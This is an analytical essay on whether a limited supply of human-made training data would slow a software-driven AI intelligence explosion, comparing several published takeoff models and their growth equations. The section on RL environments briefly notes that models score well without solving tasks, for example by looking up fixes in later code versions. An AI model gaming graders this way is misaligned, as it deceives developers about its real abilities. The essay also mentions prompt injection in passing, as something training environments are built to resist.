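# Does a Fixed Supply of Human Data Limit a Software-Driven Intelligence Explosion?

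## What is a software intelligence explosion, and where does human data enter it?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps getting faster because AI systems do the research that improves AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly constant. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Sceptics have mostly objected that chips would run short. A newer objection concerns human data, meaning the text, code, demonstrations, ratings and task designs that people produce and models learn from. Better models do not make people write or think faster, so if the process needs a steady supply of human work, the speed at which people produce it may limit AI progress.

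### The loop

AI developers improve their systems in two ways. One is to use more computing power, usually with more data. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. The other is to improve the software, which in this debate means nearly everything except the chips: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the methods for obtaining good data, and the tools that turn a trained model into an agent.

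Software progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, the computation used to train a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave investors an example in a November 2026 video transcribed by Willison (2026). If a model takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold software improvement lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multiplying physical compute by software efficiency gives effective compute, the usual measure of progress in forecasts of AI takeoff.

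Growth through chips depends on factories, power stations and money, all of which take time to expand. The software loop has none of those delays built in. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company trains a model that can do AI research without human help.
2. It turns the training chips over to running copies of that model. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the copies are numerous. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies.
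3. The copies propose ideas, run experiments and find better software.
4. The company uses the better software to run more copies on the same chips, or to train a more capable model on them. Either way it has more research capacity than before, and step 3 starts again.

In practice, companies would keep buying chips, but Eth and Davidson hold the number of chips constant to find out whether software alone could sustain the acceleration.

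Progress might not accelerate, because good ideas get harder to find. In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18, so progress slows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on. In theory, an infinite number of them fit into eight months, though physical limits would intervene well before that. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the research of the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Forecasters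 express this as the returns to software research, or *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the simplest model, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

Human data appears nowhere in this toy model. Researchers and chips are enough to produce a paper.

Parts of this feedback loop are already operating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment by the independent evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted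 most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

People still do some of the steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which is a piece of human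 data.

### What people supply

Most of a language model's training data is text that people wrote for other purposes. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict this text word by word, and in doing so learns facts, languages and programming.

Demonstrations come next, where people write out how to do a task well and the model learns to imitate them. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build the matching financial models in Excel. A reviewer commented on each one, and the banker fixed it before it went into OpenAI's systems.

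Rating responses takes less work than writing demonstrations. An annotator picks the best of several model responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of response that annotators prefer. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, a speaker from the data company Mercor credits demonstrations and ratings from crowd workers with much of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The speaker also describes a shift around 2024 towards software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who build something more elaborate.

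They build reinforcement learning (RL) environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An RL environment provides the setting and the actions the model can take. Each task in it has an instruction and a grader, the procedure that assigns the score. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug. The model can read and edit the code, its task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. Another environment is a copy of Excel, in which the model builds a table and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

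A person designs the task and the grader, but unlike in demonstrations, the model produces the attempts, often 64 or 128 per task. A few hours of human work can therefore yield a lot of training signal if the grader is sound. But models find ways to score well without solving the problem, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the code. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

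Graders are easiest to build where there is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A verifier also makes it easier to use synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model or program rather than a person. For example, a model writes many mathematics problems with solutions, and the developer keeps those that pass the check. Much professional work has no such check. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on people whose new job is to teach AI to replace them, points out that a program either runs or does not, while no objective test settles whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

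### A stock and a flow

Text that people have already written is a large but finite stock, which grows only as fast as people write more. A developer can copy it at almost no cost and use it more than once. The stock also includes existing software, which companies can turn into RL tasks by asking a model to rebuild it.

Expert work made to order is a flow, limited by the hours experts work. Project Mercury's contractors were each expected to produce one financial model a week, so 100 bankers would supply about 5,000 a year. Over the eight months that the accelerating toy model takes to run its course, they would supply about 3,500, regardless of how many generations of AI were developed in that time. Each generation would get fewer new examples than the last.

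AI companies can increase the flow of new human data by paying people to produce more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day each, less than Project Mercury pays for an hour, so these companies could presumably buy many more hours from their existing contractors.

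More hours do not automatically produce more usable data. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment builder Trajectory Labs, described a tighter limit in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. His company builds tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Building these tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. The two accounts probably describe different fields, since many people are qualified for spreadsheet work and few for specialised security work. AI research may be closer to security work.

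### Three kinds of shortage and three phases

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson distinguishes several meanings of "running out of data", using a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of *quantity* means that a developer has run out of data of a kind it already uses. For example, a developer that has trained on all of Wikipedia might benefit from another encyclopaedia of the same standard, but none exists.

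A shortage of *quality* is a lack of better examples of skills that the data already covers. Coding tasks, for example, become less useful as models improve. Once a model solves a task in about 70% of its attempts, developers may discard the task and look for a harder one, so a company can own thousands of coding tasks and still have few that improve its newest model. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data readily available from human experts and human-built artefacts.

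*Coverage* concerns skills that are missing from the data. For example, a training set may contain many finished financial models but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one. Adding more finished financial models does not fill that gap.

The category of a piece of human data depends on what data the developer already has and what it wants to teach the model. A recording of a banker's work session extends coverage if the model has never been trained on that process, but raises quality if the model has already been trained on a thousand sessions by students.

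Davidson also divides the future into three phases, and a shortage of human data would have different consequences in each. In the first, companies keep scaling up until AI matches people at AI research, which he takes to mean that a company would make roughly as much research progress with its AIs alone as with its human researchers alone. Code is abundant in this phase, but data showing good judgement about which experiments to run is scarce. The second phase is the software intelligence explosion, which happens inside data centres. AI systems begin to invent techniques that no human has written tutorials on, so part of the existing stock of human data is no longer relevant. In the third phase, AI spreads through the economy and has to learn thousands of particular jobs, often from firms' private records.

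Only the second phase is strictly an intelligence explosion. A shortage of human data in the first phase would delay the explosion, possibly for a long time, and a shortage in the third would limit how quickly the resulting AI systems took over work elsewhere. Forecasters can agree about one phase and disagree about another.

### The two theses

Some sceptics argue that the supply of human data limits the loop. AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating teams and running very large computing clusters. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told Transformer that much of the necessary data does not exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even a model that learns very efficiently cannot learn from records that nobody has made. The sceptics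 add that a model cannot invent these records, because it cannot generate faithful examples of a messy activity it does not understand. Each round of improvement would then have to wait for people to do the work, record it and judge it, however fast the other steps become. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field they are to master. Most of these sceptics predict a delay rather than a permanent stop. Reed, for example, expects small frictions to add up to several years.

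Davidson argues that automated research gets around the limit on human data. He defines software progress as getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so a loop that runs on software progress does not need an ever larger supply of data. Where automated AI researchers lack examples, they can write demonstrations, tests and RL environments themselves, and they can observe the results directly because the task is the AI research going on around them. They can also work on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. People learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less experience than self-driving cars have needed, so much more efficient learning is possible in principle. Davidson accepts that data shortages will slow the explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

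The two sides disagree about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between human data and automated research is below 1, a fixed supply of human data eventually caps output, however much research the machines do. Software progress can lift this cap if it is data-augmenting, meaning that it makes each unit of data more productive, which has the same effect as adding data.

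## How do published takeoff models treat data?

None of the five published AI takeoff models that this debate draws on has a separate input for human data, so forecasters cannot use any of them directly to predict what would happen if the supply stopped growing. Each model still depends on an assumption about data, because training requires it, but that assumption is usually part of another quantity.

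The models share a core equation, which economists call semi-endogenous growth. Research effort drives growth in software efficiency, while each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of software)^φ

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by about 52%. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If φ is 0.25, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by about 16% unless research effort rises to compensate.

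The models differ in what counts as research effort and in how better software leads to more capable AI. A shortage of human data could matter at either point.

### Capability from compute alone

Davidson built the oldest of the five, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The model starts with a brain-anchored estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, and a lower estimate for an AI that can do 20% of them. Progress between the two depends on effective compute.

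As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and AI research. That adds to research effort, which raises effective compute further. With the settings Davidson chose in 2023, the model predicted AI capable of all cognitive tasks in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. Updating his model for this faster progress moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the newest of the five models.

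This model leaves out data. It makes capability depend on effective compute, which assumes that a developer with enough compute always has enough data to use it. The amount of data needed depends on whether the effective compute comes from chips or software. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a 2022 result on how to divide a training budget, the best amount of text grows with the square root of physical compute. A developer with 10,000 times as much physical compute would therefore want about 100 times as much text. If the same gain in effective compute came from 100 times as much physical compute and a 100-fold improvement in software, the developer would want only about 10 times as much text. With a fixed stock of chips, the rule gives no reason to use more text, though the developer might still lack data of the right quality or coverage.

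Davidson's model does include other bottlenecks. If physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold, because thinking cannot fully replace physical inputs, such as the materials and machines needed to build a house. Davidson could have modelled human data in a similar way, as an input to AI research that machine thinking only partly replaces, but he did not.

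Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) treats AI progress similarly and connects it to the world economy. A planner divides the economy's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The software equation has the form given above, with dollars of research spending in place of research effort. Epoch multiplies the growth rate by a factor that shrinks to zero as software approaches a maximum level.

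A second equation in GATE converts effective compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises that share by the same amount. If AI can already do 10% of tasks, and doing all of them would take 10,000 times the effective compute at which further automation begins, then a 100-fold increase brings the share to 55%, halfway from 10% to 100%. The equation has no term for whether anyone has recorded how to do the remaining 45%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE, with median settings, predicts AI that can do all tasks in 2034.

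Epoch lists "Failure to incorporate data production" among GATE's limitations and warns that timelines could be too optimistic if data runs short while compute is plentiful. It considers this most likely for complex tasks that involve physical experiments or acting in the real world, where data is expensive to collect. Epoch suggests that a future version could include data as a complementary input alongside compute. Calling data complementary implies an elasticity of substitution low enough that extra compute would not make up for missing data.

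It defends the current version by arguing that few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for software improvements. That is a reasonable case for the model as a description of the past. The case is weaker for a future in which developers have used up most of the available text, because the importance of text would not have shown up while there was enough of it.

GATE measures research spending in dollars, so one could read it as including payments to human experts. On that reading, the model treats data as something money can buy, with the same diminishing returns as any other research spending. For chips, Epoch assumes that the cost of adding more rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, because factories and specialised equipment take time to build. The model has no similar assumption that expert work becomes more expensive when a company suddenly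 wants ten times as much of it.

GATE also does not distinguish improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from breakthroughs that give AI new ones, which hides gaps in what the training data covers. For example, a more efficient training algorithm might halve the compute needed to train an AI that writes code, but not teach it to manage a computing cluster if no one has recorded how people do that. GATE counts the efficiency gain as effective compute, which brings the automation of both tasks closer.

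### Data as part of software

The two Forethought models, one by Eth and Davidson and the other by Davidson and Houlden, leave out most of this economic detail and focus on what software can do with a fixed stock of chips.

Eth and Davidson's paper relies on a single quantity, *r*, the number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They give no date but argue that *r* could well be above 1 once AI does all the research. They count methods for obtaining good data as software, so a better way of filtering text or writing training tasks raises software efficiency. The calculation does not include the hours people spend writing the text and tasks.

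Forecasters estimate *r* from history by comparing growth in the number of researchers with growth in software efficiency. Human data was growing over the same period, so estimates of *r* include any progress it caused. Suppose software efficiency doubled 1.2 times while the research workforce doubled once, and a quarter of the gain came from additional human data. The measured *r* would be 1.2, which implies acceleration. If the supply of human data stopped growing, doubling the workforce would produce only 0.9 doublings of efficiency, and progress would slow.

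In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned this argument into a simulation. They define software as every source of AI progress except more compute, including data and the methods for obtaining it.

The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour, but the same amount of compute for experiments. With the authors' median settings, the growth equation becomes:

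growth rate of software = constant × *L*^0.3 × *C*^0.3 ÷ *S*^0.25

Here *L* is research labour, *C* is compute for experiments and *S* is the level of software. AIs do all the research, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*, and *C* stays constant. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *S*^0.3 ÷ *S*^0.25, or *S*^0.05. Each doubling of *S* makes growth about 3.5% faster. Dividing 0.3 by 0.25 gives the median *r* of 1.2.

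This acceleration is gentle, but progress is already fast when it begins. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months and that the automated researchers make progress about eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. In the simulation, *r* then declines steadily and reaches zero when software can improve no further. At the median settings, *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit, after which progress slows.

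"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" estimates a roughly 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount that chips and software together have recently produced in a year. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little trust.

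### What counting data as software assumes

Treating data as part of software means assuming that automated researchers can keep improving it along with the rest. This assumption affects Davidson and Houlden's results through their estimate of *r*, their estimate of how far software can improve, and their treatment of the compute used to generate data.

Their estimate of *r* starts at 1.4, a figure from Epoch's work on how efficiently computers learn to recognise images. They double this to 2.8 because efficient training also makes models more capable, then raise it to about 4 to allow for improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and prompting. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger collections of hardware to find new algorithms for, and finally to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen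 as a field matures.

Two of these reductions correct for the end of growth in compute, but none corrects for an end to growth in human data. The starting figure probably needs little correction, since image-recognition researchers have mostly trained on the same standard collections of labelled pictures. The increase from 2.8 to 4 is more vulnerable to such a correction, because fine-tuning has relied heavily on human demonstrations and ratings. Repeating the arithmetic with only half of that increase gives an *r* of almost exactly 1, and with none of it, *r* is about 0.8. Removing the whole increase would be too harsh, since prompting and better tools need little new human data, but the results show how close the median estimate is to the threshold. Both results are well inside the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden use.

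The correction could also go the other way. Human researchers have had limited time to clean data, write tasks and check answers. If 900 times as much labour makes that work much more productive, data could improve faster than it did in the period used to estimate *r*.

Data has an even larger role in the estimate of how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden take human learning as a reference point and ask how much more efficient learning could become. Part of their answer concerns the learning algorithm. The rest concerns what the learner has to learn from:

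- **Amount of data.** A person takes in perhaps a billion data points in 30 years, very few for a brain with about 100 trillion connections. Removing this limit might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient.
- **Relevance.** A human AI expert spends at most a third of the day on focused study of AI. Training only on relevant material might add a factor of 3 to 10.
- **Quality.** Good teachers help people learn faster, and AI could prepare still better material, including demonstrations of work beyond human ability. The authors suggest a factor of 3 to 300.

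Multiplied together, these ranges give a gain between 90-fold and 300-million-fold. The ranges for better learning algorithms multiply to between about 80-fold and 300,000-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, at least half the room for improvement beyond human learning therefore comes from data. The paper lowers its upper estimate for the total because some of the gains may overlap.

The simulation therefore assumes that data will not run out, and it also includes very large future gains from data that does not yet exist, some of it better than anything a person could produce. If AI systems could not produce such data, the limit on software would be much closer, and *r* would fall faster as software approached it.

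Generating data also uses compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will improve capabilities as much as it has in the past. They acknowledge that this is arguably aggressive, because developers may have to use significant compute to produce high-quality data. With a fixed stock of chips, that compute would have to be taken from other uses. In their growth equation, diverting half of the experiment compute to data generation would slow software progress by about 19%. That slowdown would be modest if it happened once, but serious if each new generation of AI needed a larger share of compute for data than the last.

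The paper does not model how synthetic data would be generated, and as far as its authors can tell, this does not bias the results in a particular direction. The equation has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between research labour and compute, so more labour can always compensate for fixed compute, though with diminishing returns. It has no separate elasticity for data, because *S* includes data along with everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by contrast, makes data an explicit input.

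### Data in step with algorithms

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, divides research effort more finely than the others. Its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, progress has three stages. AI first becomes an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's entire coding staff. It then matches the best human researchers at research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. From that point AI can do all the research, and the final stage runs towards superintelligence. The growth equation is:

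growth rate of software = research taste × experiment throughput ÷ *S*^β

Experiment throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments, and it depends on coding labour and compute. The default elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.87. Because this is below 1, the available compute caps throughput even with unlimited coding labour. The exponent β has the same role as φ above.

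Once AI does all the research, progress in the model can accelerate through research taste alone if taste improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the median case it does not, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the previous one. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the previous one. In the other simulations, further growth in compute can still lead to superintelligence.

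*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is more explicit about data than most takeoff models. It says a simple extrapolation of past progress could fail partly because compute, labour and data may not keep growing at the same rates. The model projects the leading company's compute and human workforce, but not data. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, writes that the model "implicitly assumes now that any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress".

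If automation made algorithms improve ten times as fast, this assumption would require data to improve ten times as fast too. If hand-made examples were the only source of better data, a company that had been buying 5,000 financial models a year from bankers would then need about 50,000. It could perhaps hire enough bankers, but it would struggle to hire enough experts for every skill it wanted to teach, especially if the speed-up arrived within months. For the assumption to hold during a fast takeoff, AI systems would have to produce most of the new data themselves.

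The assumption is easier to defend for the period before automation. Companies have been spending more on compute, researchers and human experts at the same time, so data and algorithms could plausibly keep improving together. The model's starting point also reflects the data that companies used, because the model was fitted to METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

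### Lifland's correction

With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives two main reasons. The first is that the model may contain mistakes or omit factors, since his earlier decision to distrust the AI 2027 model had turned out well. The second is data, which he notes could hold back progress either more or less than the model implies. He guesses that modelling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

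He does not say how much of the delay of about a year and a half comes from each reason, so the whole delay is not his estimate of the effect of a data shortage. He also bases the correction on judgement, without separately calculating how much data an Automated Coder would need.

The correction applies to the period before coding is fully automated. For the period afterwards, Lifland forecast faster progress than the model did, raising the probability of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reasons, which did not include data, were that AI would also automate chip design and production, and that companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. Leaving out data is reasonable if automated researchers can make their own, but otherwise the later period is when people would have the most trouble supplying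 it fast enough.

His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030, without giving data as a specific reason. But he named two plausible limitations of current AI methods, data efficiency and the ability to keep learning while in use. He thought learning from all deployed AI agents at once might compensate for poor data efficiency.

Data is also far from the largest uncertainty in the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts the model's parameters at 33 and offers an alternative with eight. One of the 33 determines whether the length of tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a much larger shift than a correction of a year and a half.

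### The 2026 updates

The group has revised its forecasts several times since, mostly towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Lifland's median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid 2030, and Kokotajlo's to mid 2028. The December post had put Lifland's median slightly later than early 2032. The main reasons for the April revision were faster growth in the length of tasks AI could complete and new models' strong performance.

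*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Both gave dates similar to those from the original method. Lifland's median became January 2030, Kokotajlo's November 2027 and Halstead's January 2029.

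The treatment of data did not change, and Lifland's paragraph about it in the AI Futures Project's August post is the same as in December. The project did add a different bottleneck to the model, the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for bottlenecks that the model might miss by requiring, in a quarter of his simulations, at least six months between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. A wait for human data could be one such bottleneck, although he does not name it.

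The November update made a much larger change. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. The median date is February 2027 in the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid 2028.

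This error was in the opposite direction from Lifland's correction for data. Progress was faster than the model predicted, even though the model already assumed that data would keep pace with algorithms. That counts against a severe data shortage in 2026, but it is weak evidence that the assumption is right. The model could have underestimated something else, such as how much AI helps with coding, and people were still supplying new data.

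### The assumptions side by side

The table shows where each model places data and how that could make its forecast wrong. "Too fast" means the model would predict progress sooner or faster than it happens.

| Model | Place of data | Implied assumption | Which way it could err |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Absent | Developers always have enough data to use their effective compute | Too fast if skills lack usable records; too slow if better data lets AI do tasks with less compute than the brain-based estimate |
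| GATE | Absent, though research spending could include it | Data never limits what more compute can automate | Too fast, by Epoch's own account, if data runs short; too slow if AI makes good data much cheaper |
| Eth and Davidson | Methods for obtaining data count as software; human work does not appear | Returns to research will hold up without growth in human data | Too fast if human data caused much of past progress; too slow if automated researchers improve data better than people did |
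| Davidson and Houlden | Part of software | Automated researchers can keep improving data, eventually beyond human quality | Too fast if *r* or the limit on software depends on new human examples; too slow if data work benefits unusually well from abundant AI labour |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Tied to algorithmic progress | When algorithms improve faster, data does too, by the same proportion | Too fast if people must supply the data, as Lifland suspects in part; too slow if data improves faster than algorithms |

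## What happens in the equations if human data stops growing?

A freeze in the supply of human data could cap AI capability, slow its growth or make almost no difference, depending on how easily better algorithms can replace data. The simplest version of the equations leaves data out, so we first derive the condition for acceleration there and then add data.

### The condition for acceleration

Take the research equation that the published models share, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to the level of software, *S*, and the equation becomes:

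growth rate of software = constant × *S*^λ ÷ *S*^φ = constant × *S*^(λ − φ)

Better software speeds up research by adding researchers (λ) and slows it down by using up the easier ideas (φ). Growth accelerates if the ratio λ ÷ φ, called *r*, is above 1. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 7%. If φ is 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10%.

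Historical estimates of *r* use the same equation. When software grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

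In this derivation, better software only increases the number of copies of the same AI, which requires no new training data. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this a labour explosion because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent.

Tadepalli objects that more researchers cannot make up for every lack of ability. The simple equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the research that a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own version of *r*, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. His baseline estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

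He does not model data, but his estimates indicate where a shortage would matter most. If it only slowed AI's progress in taking on new research tasks, it would have to remove about 70% of that progress to stop the acceleration. If it slowed efficiency gains, it would have to remove only 6 or 7% of them. A shortage could plausibly do both, since better data can help a small, cheap model match a larger one.

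### A fixed supply of data

Now let capability depend on algorithms, *A*, and human data, *D*:

capability = 2 ÷ (1/*A* + 1/*D*)

Capability is 1 when both inputs are 1. If people stop producing new data, *D* stays at 1 while algorithms improve. Capability rises to 1.82 when *A* reaches 10 and 1.98 when *A* reaches 100. It never passes 2, because better algorithms shrink 1/*A* but don't change 1/*D*. Doubling the data would raise the cap to 4, so in the long run capability can grow only as fast as the data does.

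The feedback loop weakens long before capability gets close to the cap. When *A* is 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%. When *A* is 10, it raises capability by only 0.09%, and when *A* is 100, by 0.01%. If research effort is proportional to capability, the loop's effective *r* is the original *r* multiplied by the ratio of the percentage gain in capability to the percentage improvement in algorithms. An original *r* of 1.2 therefore becomes 0.6 when *A* is 1. The effective *r* stays above 1 only while the ratio is above about 0.83, which in this example requires *A* to be less than a fifth of *D*. Once *A* passes that point, algorithms would keep improving, but at a falling rate.

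The example uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so algorithms are a poor substitute for data. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, again with equal weights on the two inputs and data held at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capability at *A* = 10 | Capability at *A* = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
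| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The cap varies widely. At 0.9 it is 512 times the starting capability, so another obstacle might well stop progress first.

Even without a cap on capability, progress may not accelerate. At an elasticity of exactly 1, capability can rise without limit, but each 1% improvement in algorithms raises it by only 0.5%, so the effective *r* stays at 0.6 and growth keeps slowing. At an elasticity of 2, algorithms gradually substitute for data. Progress slows at first, then accelerates once *A* passes 25.

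### Algorithms that stretch the data

The calculations so far assume that better algorithms don't change how much a model learns from each piece of data. Suppose instead that progress is data-augmenting. Effective data, which is the amount of data adjusted for how much a model learns from it, then grows in proportion to *A* even if people produce nothing new. Capability becomes 2 ÷ (1/*A* + 1/*A*), which equals *A*, so it is 10 when *A* is 10 and 100 when *A* is 100. Capability no longer has a cap, and *r* returns to 1.2.

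Weaker data-augmenting progress would remove the cap on capability without restoring acceleration. If effective data grows only with the square root of *A*, capability is about 18 when *A* is 100 and about 198 when *A* is 10,000. Effective data grows more slowly than *A* and increasingly determines capability's growth, so the effective *r* falls towards 0.6. With an original *r* of 1.2, acceleration lasts only if each doubling of *A* brings at least 0.83 doublings of effective data.

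Two studies estimate how algorithmic progress divides between data and other inputs, and their results differ. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law in which effective data can grow even if the dataset stays the same size. It attributes most of the algorithmic gains to data efficiency rather than to better use of the model's parameters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that innovation in image recognition expanded effective data by about 38% a year and effective compute by about 101%. Effective data therefore grew little more than a third as fast as effective compute, well below the ratio of 0.83 in the example. The 95% interval for the data figure runs from −47% to 134%, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the condition holds.

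The language result has a more basic problem, because Ho and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gain came from algorithms that use data better and how much came from better data. Any gain that came from people writing or selecting better text would not automatically continue once human data stopped improving.

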